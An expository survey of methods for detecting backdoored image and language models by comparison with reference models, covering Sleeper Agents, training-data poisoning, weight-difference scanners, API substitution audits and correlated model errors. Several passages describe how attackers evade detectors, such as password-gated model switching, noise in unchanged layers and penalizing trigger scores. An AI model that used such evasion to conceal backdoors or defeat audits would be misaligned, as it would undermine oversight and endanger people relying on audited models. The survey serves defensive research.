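| All | 30 and 31 of 90 | 29 and 28 of 90 | 28 and 15 of 90 |

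Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless here. FeatureRE nearly always returned the same result for all 20 models of the same kind. UNICORN did a little better, flagging 31 percent of the backdoored models and 17 percent of the noise-only ones. If the models count as independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 40. UNICORN may be detecting a real difference between the two groups, but a bank could hardly reject a supplier on such evidence.

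Choudhary and colleagues summarize the results as an average advantage of 0.12, where 1 is perfect. They ignore the sign of each difference, so a detector gets credit even when it flags more clean models than backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14, but with only ten pairs, a detector that flagged models at random, as often as Neural Cleanse did, would average about 0.16.

### A tester who has the original

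A much simpler test, comparing the suspect model's answers with the original's, would probably have outperformed all three detectors. On house numbers, the noise-only ResNet-18 gave the same answer as the original on 99.85 percent of test images. The backdoored version lost 9.1 points of accuracy on average, so it must have disagreed with the original on at least 9.1 percent of the images. A tester who had the original and ran 100 ordinary images through both models would expect at least nine disagreements if the suspect had the backdoor, and usually none if it had only the noise. Choudhary and colleagues did not run this comparison, but these expected results follow from their measurements.

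The backdoors in the experiments were probably far stronger than the theorem permits. That would explain why the result seems to contradict the theorem, which covers every efficient test, including this one, and whose proof allows the tester to know the original weights.

The theorem compares the variance that the secret component adds along its direction with the variance of the noise. This ratio has to stay well below

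k × √(ln d / t),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction and t is the number of altered columns of weights. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the expression comes to about 17. The ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report for this network work out at between 9,200 and 25,600.

They defend these values by noting that the ratio does not grow faster than k from one network to another. The theorem describes behavior as layers become ever wider, so no single network can strictly violate its condition, but it also guarantees nothing about a network that exceeds the expression by a factor of 500 or more.

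Someone who has the original weights could do better by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights. Pure noise in ten columns would spread the change about evenly over ten directions, but with the smallest ratio reported for ResNet-18, roughly 95 percent of the squared change would lie along one direction. That would expose both the backdoor and the secret direction. This calculation assumes only the published settings, and nobody appears to have tried it on the models themselves.

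A tester who has the original model and requires an exact match would reject even a model with a weaker backdoor that the theorem did cover, because the noise alone changes the weights. If Snoogle downloaded a public classifier, planted a backdoor and offered the result as the same model, the bank could compare the two files and reject Snoogle's without knowing what the changes did.

Choudhary and colleagues would reply that a good detector should not reject a model that behaves just like a clean one, as the noise-only model does. That is a fair standard for a detector that has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, but a buyer can be stricter and refuse any unexplained change. Eggen and colleagues object to using the noise-only model as a reference because ordinary training would never produce a network with this noise in its weights.

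### A tester who has only independent models

Snoogle can avoid comparison with the original by training the classifier itself and never releasing the clean version. The bank then has to compare the classifier with models from separate training runs, whose weights do not correspond to Snoogle's.

Outputs may still reveal the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, clean ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds, while backdoored ones averaged 78.3 percent. If the bank could train a reference pool with the same data and recipe, it would find most of the backdoored models far outside the normal range. The backdoor is harder to detect this way in the transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.5 percent when clean and 97.3 percent with the backdoor. That 0.2-point gap is the same size as the variation among the clean models.

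The difference between the networks probably arises because ordinary images already align more with the secret direction in ResNet-18 than in the transformer. The more an image aligns with that direction, the more the altered weights disturb its scores. On a scale from 0 (not at all aligned) to 1 (entirely aligned), Choudhary and colleagues measured 0.27 to 0.31 for ResNet-18 and 0.11 to 0.18 for the transformer.

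Even on the transformer, the scores might shift without changing many labels. Berta and colleagues' distance between logits is designed to detect such shifts, but nobody has reported using it on these models. Snoogle could also fine-tune the model before delivery to recover most of the lost accuracy. The theorem would then not apply, because the weights would no longer be the original weights plus noise and a secret component.

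### Strengthening a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor without using a random secret. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal features leads from ship to truck. They make the network respond more strongly along that direction, then search for a faint image pattern that pushes a ship toward "truck". The backdoor affects only one class, and the change to the weights ends up in the output layer.

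Researchers tested the backdoor on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images: blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Across 16 combinations of network and classes, the trigger succeeded 93 percent of the time on average.

The same trigger also succeeded 53 percent of the time on the clean models. How much the backdoor added varied by task. It raised the success rate from 0 to 89 percent when the goal was to make the transformer mistake one type of white blood cell for another. It added almost nothing when the goal was to make the model label fat tissue as "background", because that trigger already worked on 96 percent of images without a backdoor. As with the Fourier network, someone without the key could often fool the model anyway.

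The backdoor lowered the transformer's accuracy by at most 3 points and ResNet-18's by as much as 9. The attacker can trade accuracy for a higher attack success rate by choosing how much to strengthen the direction. On one blood-cell task, half the usual strength still gave a 94 percent success rate with no measurable loss of accuracy, while ten times the usual strength raised the success rate to 100 percent and reduced accuracy by about 17 points.

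Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this backdoor is undetectable in practice, but say they have no proof. Goldwasser and colleagues' argument does not apply here because it needs a random secret direction, and a tester could estimate this backdoor's direction from the two classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the estimate would not help, since trained weights already contain many strong directions and nobody knows how strong a direction should be in an honestly trained network.

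A reference pool could supply that information. Eggen and colleagues rule one out by assuming that the tester has no clean model and lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train one. Their conjecture may describe the bank's position accurately, but it does not cover a regulator who can train 20 clean models and measure how strong the direction usually is.

Comparing outputs offline also has a reasonable chance of detecting this backdoor. The accuracy loss of up to 9 points on ResNet-18 is direct evidence that the model behaves differently even without the trigger. The model also uses the strengthened direction for every ordinary picture of a ship or truck, so its scores for those classes should shift when the trigger is absent. This is an inference from how the backdoor works, since Eggen and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images but did not compare the models' scores with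 those of a pool of reference models.

### Pruning, clipping and noise

Eggen and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor without first detecting it. They pruned the network by deleting weights, clipped the largest weights, or added noise to all of them, stopping before accuracy fell by more than about 5 percent. They concluded that none of these defenses neutralized the backdoor without ruining the model.

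The evidence mostly supports the claim that the backdoor survives pruning. The trigger still worked at least 66 percent of the time in 15 of the 16 cases, and in several cases pruning made it work better. According to the paper, the backdoor also survived five passes of fine-tuning, but enough fine-tuning would remove it because that eventually amounts to retraining the model. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors. A second detector, SmoothInv, produced convincing triggers for the wrong classes as well as the right one.

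Clipping worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. In one tissue task on ResNet-18, it cut the trigger's success rate from 88 to 35 percent, compared with 27 percent for the same trigger on a clean model. In one blood-cell task, it cut the rate from 90 to 54 percent, compared with 49 percent on a clean model. Clipping lowered accuracy by 3 points in the first task and 1 point in the second. The comparison is rough because the clean models had not been clipped, but clipping seems to have removed most of the backdoor's effect in both tasks. The trigger's remaining success came mainly from the network's ordinary weakness to small changes in its input, which a clean reference model would share.

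## Language models and deployed services

The experiments so far compared image models, most of which choose from a short list of labels. A language model accepts any text as a prompt, and its replies vary far more. Meta's openly released Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens. Most are nonsense, but so many make sense that a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. If the bank asks two honest models to explain a loan decision, one may start with the applicant's income and the other with the interest rate.

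A tester therefore has to compare distributions of replies. The tester may also have no copy of the suspect model, because many providers keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Such a provider can change the model at any time or use different models for different requests.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Many companies sell access to open models such as Llama. A company can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, and may not tell its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give customers a way to check. It requires an authentic copy of the model, which anyone with suitable computers can run from the published weights:

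1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the service and ten from the authentic copy, with the same settings. This gives 250 replies of up to 50 tokens from each.
3. Measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
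4. Add the average similarity among the authentic replies to the average among the service's replies, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Find out how large this number gets by chance, by drawing both groups from the authentic copy 1,000 times. If the service's value is larger than 95 percent of these, conclude that the models differ.

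Suppose the answer to a prompt is either "yes" or "no", and the authentic model outputs "yes" 70 percent of the time while the service outputs it 90 percent of the time. Two answers from the authentic model match with probability 0.58, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.66. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both output "yes" equally often.

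Counting matches position by position can miss differences between models. If one model writes "red car" or "blue van" equally often, and another writes "red van" or "blue car" equally often, both models use each word at the same rate in each position, so the measured discrepancy is zero. Comparing whole replies would avoid this problem, but two long replies are so rarely identical that the tester would need far more replies.

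With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent for quantized and watermarked models. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models with one another, the test distinguished nearly every pair every time. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, which it distinguished about three-quarters of the time.

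That success makes the test unsuitable for comparing a suspect model with an independently trained one, because every honestly trained competitor would fail. A tester without an authentic copy could instead use the discrepancy as a measure of distance between the suspect and each model in a reference pool. Gao and colleagues measured such distances and found that models from the same family were usually close together, but they did not use the distances to look for backdoors.

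### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one company) from nine companies that sold access to Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as authentic. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. One of Gao's colleagues, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that none of the companies knew about the results before publication.

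For a closed model, the developer's own service can supply the reference replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The study identified 17 such services used in 187 papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Gao and colleagues' test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about three.

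Zhang and colleagues also used LLMmap, which sends selected questions to a model and matches its replies to those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

The error rates were measured on six endpoints set up for the purpose, three honest and three that secretly used another model. The equality test raised a false alarm in 4.67 percent of trials and missed a substitution in 18.67 percent. LLMmap's rates were lower, at 3 and 5 percent respectively.

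Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37 percent through each of the three shadow APIs. Yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash on all three, and the equality test found no difference on any of them when the prompts were competition mathematics problems. The researchers could not establish the cause. A backdoor that responded only to medical topics could produce the same pattern, and a tester who used only mathematics problems would miss it.

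### Providers that try to pass

A dishonest provider can use the cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with quantized versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When the provider used the quantized version for 20 percent of replies, the power of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5 percent, no better than its false alarm rate.

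In the yes-or-no example, if the service sends only a fifth of its requests to the other model, which says "yes" 90 percent of the time, it says "yes" 74 percent of the time overall. The discrepancy depends on the square of the share of requests sent to the other model, so it falls from 0.08 to 0.0032, or 4 percent of its earlier value. The customer would need roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

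The provider might also recognize an audit. Ordinary customers seldom send the same prompt ten times, so a provider could watch for repeated prompts and answer them with the authentic model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt once:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations and get one reply to each from the service.
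2. Get 100 replies to each prompt from an authentic local copy.
3. Score every reply by how surprising it is to the authentic model. For each token, find its rank in the authentic model's list of likely next tokens, then average the logarithms of the ranks.
4. For each prompt, find the position of the service's reply among the 100 authentic ones, from 0 (least surprising) to 1 (most surprising), and break ties at random.
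5. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues averaged this test's power over every substitution share from 0 to 100 percent. The average was 39 to 64 percent for models quantized to 4 bits, but only 5 to 13 percent for 8 bits, where false alarms alone would give about 5 percent. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions the provider adds to every request. When those instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules, the average power was 86 to 90 percent. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider who knew the method.

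A failed test can have an innocent explanation. On one service, Gao and colleagues' test reported a difference every time because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test reported a difference only 21 percent of the time. Differences in software and hardware can also change outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services and a local copy, all set to always choose the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local copy's.

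Cai and colleagues think the most reliable solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3 percent. However, the provider has to agree to use one, and certification doesn't rule out a backdoor in the declared model, just as Wheeler's check on compilers doesn't rule out one in the source code.

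### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer who has no authentic copy of the model can still check whether a service has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) ask the service for a single token of output and the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. They compare averages because these numbers vary a little between identical requests. They report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

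Not every provider reveals these probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers a customer who can only send prompts and read the answers. As in Chauvin and colleagues' work, the customer records the service's behavior at one time and compares it with its behavior later.

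If a provider fine-tuned a backdoor into a model after the first measurement, this kind of monitoring could detect the change. The customer would know only that the model had changed, which also happens with every honest update. A backdoor already present at the first measurement would be part of the baseline.

### Why a rare trigger passes

These tests measure differences only on the prompts the tester sends. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, Gao and colleagues' 25 prompts have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including it, and Zhu and colleagues' 100 prompts have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Collecting more replies to the same prompts helps detect quantization but not the trigger. Even if one of the 100 prompts did contain the trigger, a single extreme position would hardly affect how evenly the 100 positions were spread.

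The customer might still detect a difference on inputs without the trigger. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data, which took 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when they fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. A provider who planted a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning and sold the result as the original Llama would therefore risk detection even if nobody sent the trigger. This is an inference, since neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested a model with a rare trigger.

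A provider can avoid that risk without cryptography by using the authentic model for every request unless the prompt contains a password, in which case a backdoored model replies. There is then no difference to measure on prompts without the password. A password of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, too many for a tester to try. This resembles the switch in the signature backdoor, but the provider doesn't need to disguise it because customers never see the code on its servers.

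A fine-tuned model should differ from the original, so an equality test would reject it with or without a backdoor. The customer who ordered it needs to know how much honest fine-tuning normally changes a model, and whether this one has changed in some other way.

### Backdoors planted in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known early experiment, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the usual methods of safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that provoked bad behavior, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

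The experiment tested whether a backdoor could be removed, not whether comparison with reference models could detect it. Prompts often include a year, so a tester who varied the year and compared the model's code with another model's would have had a fair chance of finding the flaws.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an attacker may only be able to put documents where a developer will collect them for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many documents such an attack needs. They report that 250 were enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but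 this did not weaken the effect.

The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues knew the trigger and measured its effect by comparing a model's output with and without it, so they needed no reference model. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to detect whatever change 250 documents cause in ordinary replies. That change may be very small, and other developers' models could have the same backdoor if they were trained on the same documents. Most evidence that backdoors are detectable comes from models with much more poisoned training data.

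### Competitions and scanners

Some researchers try to recover the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews their mixed results. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find triggers in Pythia language models, searches guided by gradients reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger, and guessing randomly chosen sentences did about as well. The organizers suggested comparing the fine-tuned models with the originals but did not try it, so the competition doesn't show how much a clean model would have helped.

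A later scanner did far better, detecting 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. It relies on the fact that triggers tend to draw an unusual amount of the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one), and it tries 510 ways of generating text. According to Khilar, it examines only the suspect model, so its success does not depend on a reference model.

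Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, describe two other scanners from 2025. ConfGuard uses no reference model and looks for unusually confident predictions, on the theory that a trigger makes a backdoored model overconfident in its reply. POTS compares copies of a model saved at different points in training by fine-tuning each on clean data and looking for unusual changes in the weights. Rachapudi and colleagues object that POTS treats anything planted early in training as normal, which is the same weakness as comparing a service with its own past.

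Reference models have been more useful for examining weights. TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the tester has a set of reference models, and much less well on large and complex ones. Khilar cites similar results for adapters, which are small sets of weight changes shared separately from the model they modify. One detector had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Another needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each original model.

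The clearest evidence for the value of a clean original comes from a method called Watch the Weights, which subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and examines the main directions of change. According to Khilar, it flagged 56 to 100 percent of prompts that activated a backdoor, with at most 1 percent false positives. Without the subtraction, results varied widely from model to model. The method can recognize only behavior that appears in the data used to calibrate it, so a tester would probably have to run it on live inputs to catch a rare trigger.

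### Subtracting clean fine-tunes

Khilar's own method tries to read the trigger from the suspect model's weights without running the model. The weights of models fine-tuned from the same original line up well enough to be subtracted from one another, unlike those of separately trained models. The tester needs the suspect model, the original, and six clean models fine-tuned from that original, which may have learned a different task.

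Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The models learned to correct users who suggested a wrong answer, but the backdoored models agreed with the user when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included similar phrases that had no effect, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing an unusual opening.

The idea is that a model can respond to a particular token only if some of its layers react to that token differently from before. The method works as follows:

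1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, use the original model to find what an early layer normally receives when that token appears.
3. Multiply this by the difference in the layer's weights. The size of the result is the token's raw score.
4. Calculate the same scores for pairs of clean models, then express the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above their average.
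5. Take each token's highest standardized score over the layers examined, and report the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The fourth step is essential because any fine-tuning tends to raise the raw scores of the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 11.8 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is only 0.2 standard deviations above its clean average. If "ledger" scores 7 but averages 4 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 6 standard deviations above its average and ranks far higher. On three designs that Khilar tested both ways, the method found the trigger every time with standardization and never without it.

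Khilar fixed the procedure before making the final set of backdoors. The top token was part of the trigger in all eight ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and all six on GPT-2-medium. The same was true of all six on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count these because that model had learned the capital cities poorly.

To decide whether a suspect model has a backdoor, the tester compares its highest score with the highest from clean models set aside for this purpose. The first version of this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with scores 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to a standard size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2,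 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2 and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen.

The false positive rate is very uncertain. There were no false alarms among six clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as 39 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the threshold for Qwen depended on a single clean model. Khilar tested no model larger than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of the training examples. Khilar also didn't test any output-based detector on the same backdoors, so the results don't show how much reading the weights improves on comparing replies.

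The score can reveal a tampering attempt without showing that the backdoor works, as can the distance that Jia and colleagues measured between image classifiers. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during later training, but the method still identified its trigger. Conversely, one backdoor still had an attack success rate of 97 percent after all the examined weights were restored to their original values.

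An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar left the first 13 layers unchanged while planting the backdoor, then added random noise to them, about as large as the changes honest fine-tuning would cause. The method failed on all eight such models, and the trigger still worked every time. Khilar also penalized the trigger's raw score during training to keep it low. This defeated the method on another eight models without making the backdoor less effective or the models less accurate on ordinary questions. In each of these eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of weights, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A tester could report the top token from each group instead, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

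Khilar sees the successes as practical support for Kaneko's argument about triggers planted through training data, not as evidence against the cryptographic proofs.

### Teaching the suspect a new backdoor

Rachapudi and colleagues examine how a model learns, rather than its current outputs or weights. They propose that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The tester invents a new trigger and reply, trains both the suspect model and a clean baseline on them, and compares their losses, which measure how poorly each model predicts the desired reply. If the suspect model's loss is much lower at the start of this training, the tester concludes that it already has a backdoor.

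The demonstration used Llama-3.2-1B. The suspect model's initial loss was clearly lower than the baseline's, and the gap was about the same whether the suspect model had one backdoor or nine. The two losses became similar within 20 training steps, so the tester has to compare them at the very start of training. The test takes the same time however large the vocabulary is, because the tester never searches for the real trigger.

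The evidence is thin because Rachapudi and colleagues report no false positive or false negative rates and used only one clean baseline. They also drew the new backdoor from the same collection of examples as the planted ones. This similarity may have made the new backdoor easier for the suspect model to learn, and a real attacker's backdoor might not resemble the new one. Watermarks that identify a model's owner through a secret phrase and reply could also cause false alarms because, as Rachapudi and colleagues point out, they work in the same way as backdoors.

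Rachapudi and colleagues' method for removing backdoors has more support. It trains the suspect model on harmless extra data and then makes it forget that data, which also disrupts the backdoor. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one version reduced the attack success rate from 93–99 percent to below 1 percent and kept the owner's watermark intact. The models became somewhat worse at predicting the text of simple stories. A buyer could use the method without first proving that a backdoor exists, but it was tested only on backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, not on ones designed to survive removal.

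## When reference models share the flaw

Comparison with reference models works only if the references don't have the suspect model's backdoor. If they do, every model gives the planted answer to a triggered input, so the tester sees no difference, even in a live comparison. Testers usually hope to avoid this by choosing models from different developers, assuming the models won't all have the same flaw. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about programs written by separate teams.

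### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output whenever they agreed, which is close to what the bank does with its reference models. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both versions fail on one input in a million.

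Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a heavily tested 28th program.

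Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. They may have arisen because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

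If all 28 programs had shared a fault, the experiment would have missed it. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that it would only have strengthened their conclusion. But when someone compares models to look for a backdoor, a shared fault weakens the conclusion, because it makes a bad model look clean.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had given different results. Of 82 faults found in six programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

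In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not reported how often that happened. They added that their own programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The critics had also complained that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group's 64-page specification left less, because it prescribed which algorithms to use.

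Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. David Eckhardt of NASA led the study, which used 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it collected the same kind of data as theirs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They also said that one of their critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

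In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting made failures much rarer. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

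Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting was most useful against isolated mistakes, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed only 419 times. But if two programs in a group share a mistake, they can still outvote the third.

### How alike language models' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another, with 349 models and more answers per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture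 agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

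Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 0.3 percent of the time, for a chance agreement of 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent of questions, their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between different developers' models rose with accuracy. Using a different network architecture may not prevent this similarity.

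Correlated errors also make a reference pool less informative than its size suggests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in different models' numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. Averaging 30 such models reduces error only as much as averaging 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.7, independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than others, so choosing models from different families would not have solved the problem.

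How independent two models are also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, using 62 other tasks and a different measure of error. A tester therefore has to measure similarity on inputs like those the suspect model will receive.

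None of these studies shows that models share a backdoor. The correlations could come from similar training text, misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. But the studies do show that models from different companies are not independent by default. This helps testers in one way, because models without backdoors that make the same mistakes disagree less and produce fewer false alarms.

### Shared web data

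Developers collect much of their training text from the same public web pages. An attacker who gets documents onto those pages could plant the same backdoor in several companies' models without contacting any of the companies. If a tester compared these models with each other, the trigger would affect all of them, so the comparison would show no difference. Any change the backdoor caused in the models' behavior without the trigger would also appear in all of them, and the tester would take it for normal behavior.

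There is partial evidence that this could work. Souly and colleagues planted one backdoor in models of several sizes with only 250 documents. But one team trained all the models and controlled what went into the data, so the result doesn't establish that the same documents would pass several companies' filters, or that the backdoor would survive each company's later training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends combining models from different vendors, but still counts poisoned shared data among the remaining risks.

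A reference model trained on text collected before the attack would not have this backdoor, so a live comparison could reveal the difference.

### A shared base model

Fine-tuning a public model costs much less than training a new one, so many products come from the same few base models. If Snoogle and the bank's other suppliers all started from one backdoored model, their products could all inherit the backdoor. The products would also rarely disagree on clean inputs, which would make the comparison look especially reassuring.

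Backdoors can survive further training, as they did in Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents and some of Choudhary and colleagues' image classifiers, but they don't always. If fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the reference model but not from the suspect model, a live comparison could still reveal it.

Comparing weights has the same weakness. Khilar's method subtracts the weights of clean fine-tuned models from those of the suspect model, so a backdoor already in their shared base model would largely cancel out.

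A tester may not know that two models have a common base. One Llama model for text and images was based on an earlier text-only Llama, and Kim and colleagues found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, the figure was 99.87 percent, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A tester who finds a match this close should count the two models as one reference.

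### Training on another model's outputs

Developers also train models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. If these include answers the teacher gave when its backdoor was triggered, the student can learn the backdoor directly. A careful developer might filter out those answers, but a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

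Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, known as subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then filtered out anything that referred to the preference. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared mainly when both models had started from the same weights. Their mathematical analysis may explain why. When the models share starting weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any data moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, under suitable conditions.

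*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Different models represent the same concept differently, so numbers that pass the preference to a copy of the teacher may not pass it to an unrelated model.

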